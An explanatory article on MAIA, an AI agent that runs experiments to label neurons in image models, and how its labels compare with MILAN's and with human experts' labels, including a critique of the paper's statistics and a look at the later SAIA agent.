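# How well MAIA describes neurons in vision models, compared with human experts

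## How MAIA investigates and labels a neuron

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is an AI system that runs experiments on other AI systems. Given one small component of an image-recognition network, it works out which pictures make that component respond and writes a label for it in English. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks have learned. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduced the system and compared its labels with labels that human experts wrote using the same tools. All seven authors worked at CSAIL, the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

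### Neurons and one-pass labels

An image model passes a picture through a stack of layers, each made up of many neurons, also called units. For each image, a neuron returns a number called its activation, which is higher when the neuron responds more strongly. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel of a layer. The network applies the same small detector at every position in the picture, which gives a grid of values called an activation map. MAIA takes the highest value on the map as the neuron's activation for that image and uses the rest of the map to see where in the picture the response came from.

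Neurons acquire their behavior during training, so nobody knows in advance what a given one will respond to. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron that responds to patches of grass only when animals are nearby. Another neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

Written labels let a person search thousands of neurons for the few relevant to a question. Hernandez and colleagues studied networks trained on photos in which every face had been blurred to protect privacy. They searched the neurons' labels for words such as "face" and "nose", checked the matches by eye, and still found 142 neurons that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the unblurred photos. In a different network, they used labels to find neurons that responded to text printed on the pictures. Deleting 13 of those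 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on test photos with misleading words.

The labels in both cases came from MILAN, a captioning model that the same group built. MILAN starts from a neuron's dataset exemplars, the real images that activate it most. It uses 15 per neuron, each masked so that only the region behind the response stays visible. The researchers had already shown such sets to crowd workers, three for each of about 20,000 neurons, and asked what the visible regions had in common. From the resulting 60,000 or so answers they trained a model to propose descriptions for new sets. MILAN ranks its candidates by this score:

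log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would write description d after seeing exemplars E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term lowers the scores of stock phrases that would fit almost any neuron. The constant λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls the size of this penalty.

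MILAN does all this in one pass and never tests the result. This is a weakness because 15 pictures can share a dozen properties. If every exemplar shows a man in a suit, nobody can tell from the exemplars alone whether the neuron responds to the suit, the collar or the man's chin. The exemplars also include only the images that activate the neuron most, so a second concept that activates it a little less may not appear among them. Hernandez and colleagues themselves called MILAN's descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy", and published some of its errors. In one case, MILAN wrote "Noodle dishes" for a neuron that a person had described as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

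Rott Shaham and colleagues say on MAIA's project page that such methods generate hypotheses but fall short of causal explanation. To learn what causes a neuron to respond, someone has to change one thing in a picture and see whether the activation changes.

### From a text-only agent to MAIA

The idea of having a language model run those experiments came a year before MAIA, in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions with known behavior. Language models had to work out what each function did by calling it on inputs they chose. One function scored words by how closely they related to road transport. GPT-4 first tried a handful of unrelated words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost nothing for the others. GPT-4 then tried bicycles, airplanes, buses, boats and helicopters, and concluded that the function picked out ground transportation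 vehicles.

That run went well, but the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because it was hard to know which inputs to try first. GPT-4 tended to begin with everyday words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers gave it ten inputs to start with, two of them relevant, its success rate on functions of this kind rose from 56% to 89%. It did just as well on these functions by describing the ten inputs without running any experiments. But on functions that encode facts, such as the capital of each country, its success rate was 92% with both starting inputs and experiments, compared with 74% with the inputs alone and 78% with experiments alone.

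MAIA applies that combination to images. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham says the aim is to "create an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". When prompted with other tasks, it has also identified neurons that rely on misleading cues, such as the scenery behind a dog, and looked for kinds of images that a classifier tends to get wrong.

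### The loop

MAIA plans using its backbone, a vision-language model that takes in text and images and outputs text. The original paper used OpenAI's GPT-4V. The MIT team did no extra training, but gave GPT-4V a long prompt and a library of code that it can call. MAIA can therefore start on a new image model without the tens of thousands of human descriptions that MILAN needed.

MAIA receives two texts at the start of a run. The first documents the library and includes worked examples. One part of the library lets programs run images through the neuron under study and read its activations, and the other provides tools for making and inspecting images. The second text contains the task, which is to describe the visual concepts that maximally activate the neuron. It also includes a warning that a neuron may respond to something very specific, something general, or several unrelated things,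 and a request to test both broad and narrow ideas.

GPT-4V often requests the exemplars first, though this step is optional. After looking at the results, it summarizes what the activating images have in common and writes a numbered list of hypotheses. These can be competing explanations of the same images, the same explanation at different levels of generality, or combinations such as "dogs OR cars OR birds".

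Next, GPT-4V writes a short Python program to test its hypotheses. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the neuron's activation for each image, along with a copy of the image in which everything outside the responding region is dark. GPT-4V uses these results to revise its hypotheses and then writes another program, running one experiment at a time. If a result looks doubtful, it may repeat the experiment, with or without changes.

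At this stage, GPT-4V is instructed to update its hypotheses only when the new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did. This rule presumably keeps the search moving toward whatever the neuron responds to most. But it is a little odd, because it also seems to give less weight to low activations, which in an ordinary experiment would be the evidence against a hypothesis.

The loop ends when GPT-4V is confident, after several experiments, that it has proved or disproved every hypothesis on its list. The prompt sets no minimum number of rounds, and MAIA sometimes stopped too early. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA with locally run models and prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

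MAIA must answer with a longer [DESCRIPTION] followed by a short [LABEL]. The description should be specific, such as "dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog", and include every relevant aspect. If the neuron responds to more than one concept, the description joins them with "OR". The prompt gives "wheels on cars" and "grass surrounding animals" as examples of the right length for a label. Each unrelated concept gets its own label.

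### The tools

GPT-4V can process images, but it depends on MAIA's library of tools to search a dataset or generate images, such as a photograph of a horse with horns.

MAIA's exemplar tool works roughly like the first step of MILAN. It runs the neuron on the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and returns the 15 images with the highest activations, masked to show the responsible regions. These are the only real photographs MAIA uses, and all the other images it tests on the neuron are synthetic.

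MAIA makes new images by writing captions for Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator. This lets it test a concept in settings that the exemplars don't show, or compare scenes that differ in a single detail. One worked example in the library has a fox and a rabbit watching a movie at night, then a bear in place of the rabbit, then the original pair at sunrise. Stable Diffusion generates each image separately, so the images may also differ in ways the captions don't mention.

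Editing images gives tighter control. MAIA supplies a caption, such as "a dog standing on grass", and an instruction, such as "replace the dog with a cat". The tool generates a picture from the caption, edits it with a model called InstructPix2Pix, and returns both versions. If the edit works, the two pictures differ in only one respect, which is probably the cause of any difference in the neuron's activation. Edits can also create images that a photo collection wouldn't contain. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse. MAIA's prompt calls for replacements and forbids instructions that begin with "remove", because the editing model often fails to remove things.

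Another tool helps keep GPT-4V's hypotheses from biasing how it interprets images. If GPT-4V has just proposed that a neuron responds to bow ties, it is likely to find bow ties in the next batch of images. MAIA can therefore pass the images to a second instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the experiments or hypotheses. This instance describes the highlighted region of each image or summarizes what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues noticed that MAIA used this tool when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. The tool is optional, so it protects against this bias only when GPT-4V uses it.

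The last tool is a log. Later experiments can't use results that a program doesn't log, so the prompt requires every program to end by logging something, and GPT-4V selects what to log. Once MAIA has computed the exemplars, the log can also include a reminder to keep experimenting if the new images fall below an activation threshold.

These arrangements reflect the models available at the time. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, an agent whose library is based on MAIA's. But SAIA writes free-form code, can reuse variables from earlier experiments and can display its results in any layout. It can also run on newer backbones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

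### The bow-tie neuron

In an example MIT CSAIL describes, MAIA began with a neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal dress and close-ups of their chins and necks. Several labels would have fit these images, and a one-pass method would have had to choose one at this point. MAIA instead listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as rival hypotheses for what the neuron might respond to.

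Formal dress and chins tend to appear together in the photographs, so MAIA generated and edited synthetic images to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to an image of a human face, and the neuron's activation increased.

The face already had a chin and an expression before the edit, so if the neuron responded only to one of those, adding a bow tie should have made little difference. The rise in activation is therefore evidence that neckwear matters, and the exemplars alone could not have provided it. Rott Shaham compares the procedure to "a real scientific experiment".

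After a single edit, the neuron might still be responding to bow ties in particular, to anything worn at the throat, or to neckwear only when a person is wearing it. MAIA's tools allow it to test these possibilities. In one of the paper's examples, it tries a bow tie on a child and on a pet, so that one image has a bow tie but no human chin.

### The three models

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA label neurons in three image models trained in different ways. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network trained as a supervised classifier, on photographs that people had already sorted into categories. DINO is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. It was trained by self-supervision, using images without labels. The third model is the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanies them. The encoder is a ResNet-50,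 a smaller network of the same family as ResNet-152.

The neurons come from early and late convolutional layers in the two ResNets and from MLP layers in DINO. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each patch separately. MAIA uses the same interface for all three models, and only the model name, layer and neuron number change.

The MIT team built artificial neurons using Grounding DINO (called "Grounded DINO" in the MAIA paper), an object detector that finds the objects named in a text prompt. This detector is a different system from the DINO whose neurons MAIA labeled.

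## Predicting the activations of real neurons

Nobody knows the right label for a neuron in a trained network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues judged labels by how well they predict the neuron's behavior. A good label should make it possible to pick new images that activate the neuron strongly. They tested labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts for 100 randomly sampled neurons from each of the three image models. In their abstract, they call MAIA's labels "comparable" to the experts', and MIT CSAIL describes them as "often on par". The detailed results support this for CLIP, but much less for ResNet-152 and probably DINO.

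### The expert labels

The experts were eight interpretability researchers who knew Python. They received MAIA's prompt and library of tools, wrote their own programs in a notebook, and returned a description and label in MAIA's format. The comparison therefore mostly tests judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The experts also used the same unreliable image generator and editor as MAIA, so their labels may not be the best that people could produce.

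The experts labeled 25% of the neurons in each layer, or about 25 per model. They used a median of 7 interactions per neuron, but as many as 39 for some difficult ones. Only one expert labeled each neuron, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree about a neuron, or how much the experts' score depends on which expert labeled which neurons.

### How the test scores a label

Suppose one method labels a neuron "intricate masks". GPT-4 uses the label to write seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the label is right, such as "A Venetian mask" and "A tribal mask", and seven for neutral images, such as "A red bus". It does the same for the other two methods' labels, which makes 42 prompts for the neuron.

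For each label, a second instance of GPT-4 then picks seven prompts from the whole pool that the label most implies (positive) and seven that it least implies (neutral). DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, turns these prompts into images, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation on each one. A label does well if its positive images activate the neuron strongly and its neutral images don't.

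Pooling the prompts can catch incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and MAIA's label mentions only trains, the pool may still include prompts about dogs from another method's label. GPT-4 could then choose a dog picture as a neutral image for MAIA's label, and the neuron's strong response to it would count against MAIA.

This only works if another method has detected the dogs and GPT-4 picks the dog prompts over the red bus prompts. GPT-4 has plenty of other options, because half of the prompts in the pool were meant to be neutral. The test penalizes labels that are true but too narrow even less. "Venetian masks" would probably attract the same mask prompts as "intricate masks" and score about as well, even if the neuron responds to every kind of mask. A later outside test used a correlation over a whole image set, which is better suited to finding such errors.

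Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their test "primarily discriminates between labeling procedures". If every method misses a concept, the pool may contain no pictures of it, and all the labels can look better than they are. The scoring also relies on other AI models, so a good label's score would change if GPT-4 misread the label or DALL-E 3 drew a prompt badly. GPT-4 might also interpret labels written by the closely related GPT-4V more easily than those written by people, though the researchers report no test of this.

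### Results by model

The table shows the mean activations that Rott Shaham and colleagues published. Each gap is the positive mean minus the neutral mean. The last three rows show the DINO averages, recalculated from the results for individual layers.

| Model | Measure | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | Positive | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| | Neutral | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
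| | Gap | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| CLIP | Positive | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| | Neutral | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| | Gap | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| DINO, as published | Positive | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| | Neutral | −0.32 | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| | Gap | 1.35 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| DINO, recalculated | Positive | 1.03 | 1.93 | 2.75 |
| | Neutral | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.55 |
| | Gap | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |

MAIA beat MILAN on positive images in all three models. On CLIP, it also scored slightly higher than the experts. But on ResNet-152, it closed only about 44% of the gap between MILAN and the experts, so calling it "on par" with the experts is generous for that model.

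The published DINO averages on positive images are almost equal for MAIA and the experts, but the published averages don't match the layer results. Weighting each layer by its number of neurons gives neutral means of about −0.22 for MAIA and −0.55 for the experts. The published figures are 0.54 for MAIA and −0.23 for the experts, so the two appear to have been swapped, and 0.54 appears to be missing its minus sign. The paper's tool experiments, described below, support this correction, since they give MAIA a neutral mean of −0.23 on DINO.

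There is a bigger problem with the experts' positive mean. On DINO, the same weighting reproduces the published 1.03 for MILAN and 1.93 for MAIA, but it gives the experts 2.75 instead of 1.97. On ResNet-152 it gives them 4.03 instead of 4.15. Slightly uneven numbers of expert labels per layer could explain that small difference, but seem unlikely to explain the one on DINO. The experts' published values, 1.97 and −0.23, are almost identical to MAIA's values in the tool experiments, 1.98 and −0.23, so MAIA's results may have ended up in the experts' column. If the layer results are right, MAIA's score on DINO was only about halfway between MILAN's and the experts'.

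Raw averages also give more weight to neurons with larger activations. To correct for this, Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each neuron's activations by its 95th-percentile value. They did this only for ResNet-152 and CLIP, because the method treats zero as a neuron's minimum and DINO's activations can be negative.

They report that the trends stayed the same, but the experts' lead on ResNet-152 grew a lot. On positive images, MILAN scored 1.51, MAIA 1.63 and the experts 2.34, so MAIA's score was only about 14% of the way from MILAN's to the experts'. On CLIP, MAIA scored 1.90, MILAN 1.53 and the experts 1.40.

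CLIP-Dissect, a simpler method, also came close to MAIA on two of the models. It uses CLIP to match a neuron's responses to a list of possible concepts, without running follow-up experiments. Its positive means were 3.37 on ResNet-152 and 3.36 on CLIP, just below MAIA's. Its neutral means were also lower, so the gaps between its positive and neutral means, 2.23 and 1.81, were slightly larger than MAIA's. MAIA was far ahead only on DINO, where CLIP-Dissect's positive mean was 0.44. Nearly all of that lead came from one layer, MLP 9.

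### Results by layer

The next table gives the gap in activation between positive and neutral images in each layer, calculated from the published means. A gap near zero means the labels were almost useless for predicting which images would activate the neurons. The experts labeled about a quarter of the neurons counted in the second column.

| Layer | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
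| ResNet-152 conv. 1 | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152 res. 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152 res. 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-152 res. 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152 res. 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| DINO MLP 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DINO MLP 3 | 5 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| DINO MLP 5 | 20 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| DINO MLP 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
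| DINO MLP 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| DINO MLP 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| CLIP res. 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP res. 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| CLIP res. 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP res. 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

The experts' clearest leads are in the later layers of ResNet-152 and DINO. In ResNet's res. 3, their positive images averaged 2.59, compared with 1.28 for both MAIA and MILAN, so MAIA's extra experiments apparently gave it no advantage over MILAN there. In DINO's MLP 9, the experts' positive images averaged 8.64, compared with 6.31 for MAIA.

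In five of the early layers, by contrast, the experts' neutral images activated the neurons more than their positive images did. MAIA did a little better, but the gaps between its positive and neutral activations in those layers were also small. Early neurons often respond to simple features such as edges and colors, which appear in almost any picture. A red bus has many edges, for example, so it may be a poor neutral image for an edge detector.

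For CLIP, MAIA's lead over the experts in the overall positive mean comes from res. 1 and res. 2, where the experts' labels had no predictive value in this test. The best evidence that MAIA matched good expert labels is in res. 4, where MAIA's positive mean was 4.90 and the experts' was 4.92.

These layer results are not very reliable. Experts labeled a quarter of the neurons, and DINO's MLP 1 and MLP 3 had five each, so the expert figures for those two layers probably rest on one label each. MLP 9 had only about six expert labels. The published layer table has no error bars, and one unusual neuron could change a layer's mean considerably.

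A few layers with large activations also dominate the model averages. Without MLP 9, MAIA's positive mean on DINO would fall from 1.93 to about 0.46. The averages for MAIA and MILAN appear to cover all 100 neurons per model, while the experts' averages cover only the roughly 25 they labeled. But the tool experiments used the experts' subset, and MAIA's positive means on that subset were similar: 3.56 on ResNet-152, 1.98 on DINO and 3.62 on CLIP.

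### When people make the predictions

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran another test that avoided several of these problems by using real photographs and human judges. Crowd workers read a description of a neuron and looked at four sets of four ImageNet images. One set strongly activated the neuron, and the other three were random. The workers had to choose the activating set, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The test covered 25 neurons per model, and ten people did each task.

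| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Expert descriptions were the most useful on all three models, and MAIA's came second. On each model, MAIA's score was around 60% of the way from MILAN's to the experts'. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 6 percentage points either way, so the experts' lead on CLIP could be due to chance. Their 14-point lead on DINO is well outside the intervals, which fits the recalculated average of 2.75 better than the published 1.97. However, the intervals seem to treat all 250 answers per model and method as independent. Those answers cover only 25 neurons, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

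The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because workers only had to tell strongly activating images from random ones. A description could leave out a lot and still let them choose the right set.

### Changing MAIA's tools

To find out which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues reran MAIA with some of them removed or replaced. One version had dataset exemplars but couldn't generate images, another could generate images but had no exemplars, and a third used DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The paper gives exact results for three setups, shown here as positive means with neutral means in parentheses.

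| Model | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 (1.54) | 3.56 (1.33) | 4.64 (1.53) |
| DINO | 1.48 (−0.37) | 1.98 (−0.23) | 1.88 (−0.27) |
| CLIP | 2.34 (1.90) | 3.62 (1.75) | 4.34 (1.90) |

The paper labels the middle column only "SD-v1.5", which could mean the full system or the version without exemplars. It is probably the full system, because the neutral means for ResNet-152 and CLIP are identical to full MAIA's in the main results, and the DINO mean is within 0.01 of the recalculated figure.

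On that reading, generating images helped MAIA a lot on CLIP, raising its positive mean from 2.34 to 3.62. It also clearly helped on DINO. On ResNet-152, the positive mean hardly changed, although the neutral mean improved. MAIA apparently could achieve most of its performance there with exemplars alone, which may also be why a one-pass method like CLIP-Dissect performed about as well.

Switching to DALL-E 3 raised the positive means for ResNet-152 and CLIP but slightly lowered the one for DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of MAIA's tools limits it more than its skill in using them does. They may be right, but DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so MAIA could have scored higher because it had learned what activates a neuron in DALL-E's images specifically.

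For the same reason, MAIA's 4.64 on ResNet-152 doesn't show that it is better than the experts, who scored 4.15. The experts presumably worked with the standard library, which uses Stable Diffusion. A fair comparison would give them DALL-E 3 as well.

### Experts as a standard

Matching the experts' descriptions means little if those descriptions are wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, studied this problem in language models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the parts of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. They compared its explanations with those that researchers had published for six circuit-analysis tasks.

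Some of the disagreements came from flaws in the published explanations. For example, researchers had described one component of the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In another circuit, the agent found several components whose behavior didn't consistently match their published role.

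MAIA's test on real neurons is less vulnerable to such errors because it doesn't treat the experts' labels as the right answers. It scores both MAIA's labels and the experts' against the neuron's activations, so a bad expert label gets a low score. But a claim that MAIA is on par with experts still depends on how good the expert labels were. In the early layers of CLIP, MAIA did better than the experts mainly because the experts' labels scored poorly.

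Haklay and colleagues also found that their agent, which made an average of 14 tool calls per component, did no better overall than a version of Claude that read a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. Similarly, CLIP-Dissect scored close to MAIA on two models. The language-model result is harder to interpret, because Claude had memorized at least one of the published circuits and could guess plausible answers for others without running any experiments.

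### Newer backbones

Nobody appears to have repeated the expert comparison with a backbone from 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes running MAIA with GPT-4o, which cost less and performed better than GPT-4V. However, that version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the study compared automated methods.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue that a simpler loop is enough. A small language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's mean activation on the images guides the next proposal. Their system outperformed CLIP-Dissect on most measures across several image models, but their main comparison includes neither MAIA nor human experts.

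## Artificial neurons with known answers

Neurons in a trained network have no verified labels, since even an expert's label is only a conclusion from a handful of experiments. Tests on real neurons can therefore show which labels predict activations better, but not whether any label is correct. Rott Shaham and colleagues addressed this by building synthetic neurons whose correct labels they chose in advance. Their earlier FIND benchmark applied the same idea to functions with known behavior.

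### Building the neurons

Each synthetic neuron is built to respond to a concept, such as "stripes". When MAIA runs an image through the neuron, Grounding DINO searches for stripes and draws a box around each match. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) then outlines what is in each box. The neuron returns an activation and a copy of the image with the outlined region highlighted, just as a real neuron does in MAIA's library. The activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the concept is present.

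The detector discards weak matches, using cutoffs of 0.3 for the box and 0.25 for its similarity to the text. This probably makes synthetic neurons easier to study than real ones, which often respond weakly to many things. MAIA used its usual tools and procedure, but the 15 exemplars came from CC3M, a large set of captioned web images, instead of ImageNet.

The concepts came from the human descriptions of real neurons that the group had collected to train MILAN, so the answers resemble things that people have seen real neurons respond to. This choice may also have given MILAN a small advantage, since it learned to write labels from the same descriptions.

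The neurons come in three types:

| Type | What activates it | Examples | Number listed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Monosemantic | One concept | Stripes; tail; pizza | 45 |
| Polysemantic | Either of two concepts | Dog or instrument; truck or train | 24 |
| Conditional | One concept, but only if another is present | Dog with a leash; suit with a tie | 19 |

The paper gives the total as 85 neurons, but its appendix lists 88. One of the paper's examples, a neuron for "trains OR instruments", isn't on the list, although trains and instruments both appear there in other pairs. The list may not exactly match the set the MIT team tested, but a difference of three neurons would hardly affect the results.

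The last two types are harder to label. If a picture contains both of a polysemantic neuron's concepts, the neuron returns the average of the two confidence scores, so adding a trumpet to a picture of a dog won't push the activation above the higher of the two scores, and may lower it. If Grounding DINO generally gives dogs higher confidence scores than instruments, the 15 exemplars might show only dogs, and MAIA would have to come up with instruments on its own. Even if it did, it might ignore a weaker response to a trumpet, because it is prompted to update its hypotheses only when activations rise.

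Exemplars for a conditional neuron can mislead in another way. The neuron for a dog with a leash highlights the dog and returns the score for the dog, but only if the detector also finds a leash. "Dogs" would fairly describe every highlighted region. To discover the condition, MAIA has to notice the leashes in the darkened part of the images and then try a dog without one.

### The forced-choice test

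Because the correct labels were known, people could compare the methods' descriptions with them directly. Rott Shaham and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judge saw a neuron's correct label and a description from each of two methods, then picked the description that matched the label better. For a neuron labeled "tail", for example, the choice was between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten judges made each comparison. They were all based in the US, had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and earned 10 cents per answer.

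Unlike the activation test, this scoring doesn't depend on how GPT-4 interprets a label or how DALL-E 3 draws a prompt. The table shows the results with the paper's margins of error and margins calculated from its stated numbers of neurons and judges.

| Comparison | Preference rate | Neurons | Printed margin (points) | Calculated margin (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAIA over MILAN | 73% | About 85 | 0.04 | 3 |
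| MAIA over experts | 53% | About 21 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Experts over MILAN | 83% | About 21 | 0.05 | 5 |

The three rates aren't all based on the same neurons. Experts labeled only a quarter of the set, using the same method as for the real neurons, so the two comparisons that involve them cover about 21 neurons. The comparison between MAIA and MILAN presumably covers all 85.

For MAIA against the experts, 21 neurons and 10 judges make about 210 answers. If each answer is independent, the 95% margin is:

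1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 210) ≈ 0.07

The true preference rate could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 60%, so 53% can't be distinguished from a tie. Judges chose MAIA's description about 111 times and the expert's about 99 times. If six of the choices for MAIA had gone to the expert instead, the result would have been even.

The printed margins and the stated counts can't both be right, because a margin of 0.1 points would take nearly a million answers. The printed values are within a factor of two of the *squared* standard errors, so someone may have left out a square root. In the paper's other crowdsourced test, where people matched descriptions to photographs, 250 answers per method gave margins of 4 to 6 points, which is consistent with the calculation here.

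Even a margin of error of 7 points is probably too small, because ten judges who compare the same two descriptions will often agree. If they always agreed, the test would effectively have only 21 observations, and the margin would be about 21 points. The real margin is somewhere in between. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that judges "even slightly preferred" MAIA's labels to the experts', but the data are also compatible with a modest preference for the experts.

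MAIA's and the experts' wins over MILAN are much more secure. They would hold even under the most pessimistic assumption about agreement between judges.

The three rates are also somewhat inconsistent. The experts beat MILAN by odds of about 4.9 to 1, and MAIA beat MILAN by about 2.7 to 1. If each method had a fixed strength, dividing these odds would give the experts odds of 1.8 to 1 over MAIA, so judges would have preferred the experts' descriptions about 64% of the time, but they did so 47% of the time. Perhaps MAIA did unusually well on the quarter of the neurons that the experts labeled, or the discrepancy is mostly noise from a small sample. MAIA's rate against MILAN on that quarter alone would help to show which, but the paper doesn't report it.

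A forced choice also measures only which description is closer to the answer. Two excellent descriptions would split the votes evenly, and so would two bad ones. The 53% therefore doesn't show how many of MAIA's or the experts' labels were correct.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran their activation test on the synthetic neurons. MAIA's labels again predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. The two tests gave consistent results, though the activation test has the same weaknesses here as on real neurons.

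### What the synthetic neurons leave out

A synthetic neuron can only respond to something that Grounding DINO can find and SAM can outline. The MIT team checked by hand that the two models could do this consistently for every concept on the list. This check made the answer key more reliable but limited the test to simple concepts, mostly everyday objects, body parts and colors.

Rott Shaham and colleagues couldn't reproduce low-level processing, such as edge detection, with synthetic neurons. They also couldn't reproduce responses to abstract visual patterns, such as the wheel-and-spoke arrangement that flower petals share with bicycle tires. Edge detectors are common in the early layers of image models. In most of the early layers the team tested, MAIA's labels and the experts' were both nearly useless for predicting activations, though both worked well in the first layer of ResNet-152.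 So the synthetic test may leave out many of the neurons that are hardest to label. Every synthetic neuron is also built to have a short, correct English label, which a real neuron may not have.

The published preference rates also combine the three types of neuron, and just over half of the listed neurons have a single concept. If judges preferred MAIA to MILAN 90% of the time on those neurons and only 55% on the rest, the combined rate would still be 73%. An incomplete label can also win a forced choice. For a neuron that responds to dogs or instruments, "dogs" is only half right, but it would easily beat "furry textures". So these results can't show how often MAIA found both concepts of a polysemantic neuron.

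### Classifiers with two dependencies

The closest evidence on that question comes from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, which Rott Shaham co-wrote. It tests whole image classifiers instead of neurons. SAIA's developers built 130 classifiers that each recognize an object but also depend on something else about the picture. For example, one detects birds but gives them full scores only when they are on a beach.

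The classifier is built much like a conditional neuron. Grounding DINO finds the bird, and a second model checks for a beach. If there is no beach, the classifier lowers its score. The agent is told from the start that the classifier is meant to detect birds, and it has to discover that the score also depends on beaches.

SAIA begins much as MAIA does, by proposing explanations and testing them on generated and edited images, but it then checks its conclusion. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images show the target object, but only the first ten include the attribute SAIA identified. An image generator makes the images from the prompts, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores, reconsiders its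 conclusion, and starts another round of experiments. It can do this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

This is essentially the activation test from MAIA's evaluation, except that the agent runs it during its own investigation. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it would also work on a model that nobody understands yet. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear classifier gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. During the check, pictures of children playing with the bear scored high whatever the setting, so SAIA changed its explanation.

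The developers compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no self-check. They also compared it with a one-pass method modeled on MILAN, and with running ten MAIA-style agents and keeping the explanation that best predicted the classifier's scores. When the dependencies were strong, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred SAIA's explanations to those of each alternative in about 60% of comparisons. Checking and revising one conclusion evidently worked better than choosing the best of ten independent attempts. SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agent was about the same as its lead over the one-pass method, so experiments without a self-check may have added little here.

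The developers then built ten more classifiers with two dependencies each. They used five pairs of dependencies, such as wood and beach settings for a bench detector, and made an "and" version and an "or" version for each pair. In the "and" version, a bench gets a full score only if it is wooden and on a beach. In the "or" version, either is enough. The table shows how many dependencies each agent found.

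| Version | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "And" (5 classifiers) | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| "Or" (5 classifiers) | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The MAIA-style agent never found both dependencies. In four of the five "and" cases, it found one and missed the other, and a half-right answer like that could still be chosen in a forced-choice test.

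The self-check helped a lot in the "and" cases because it can show SAIA that a description is missing a condition. For example, if SAIA concludes that the bench classifier prefers wooden benches, the check generates wooden benches in various places, and most of them score low because they aren't on a beach.

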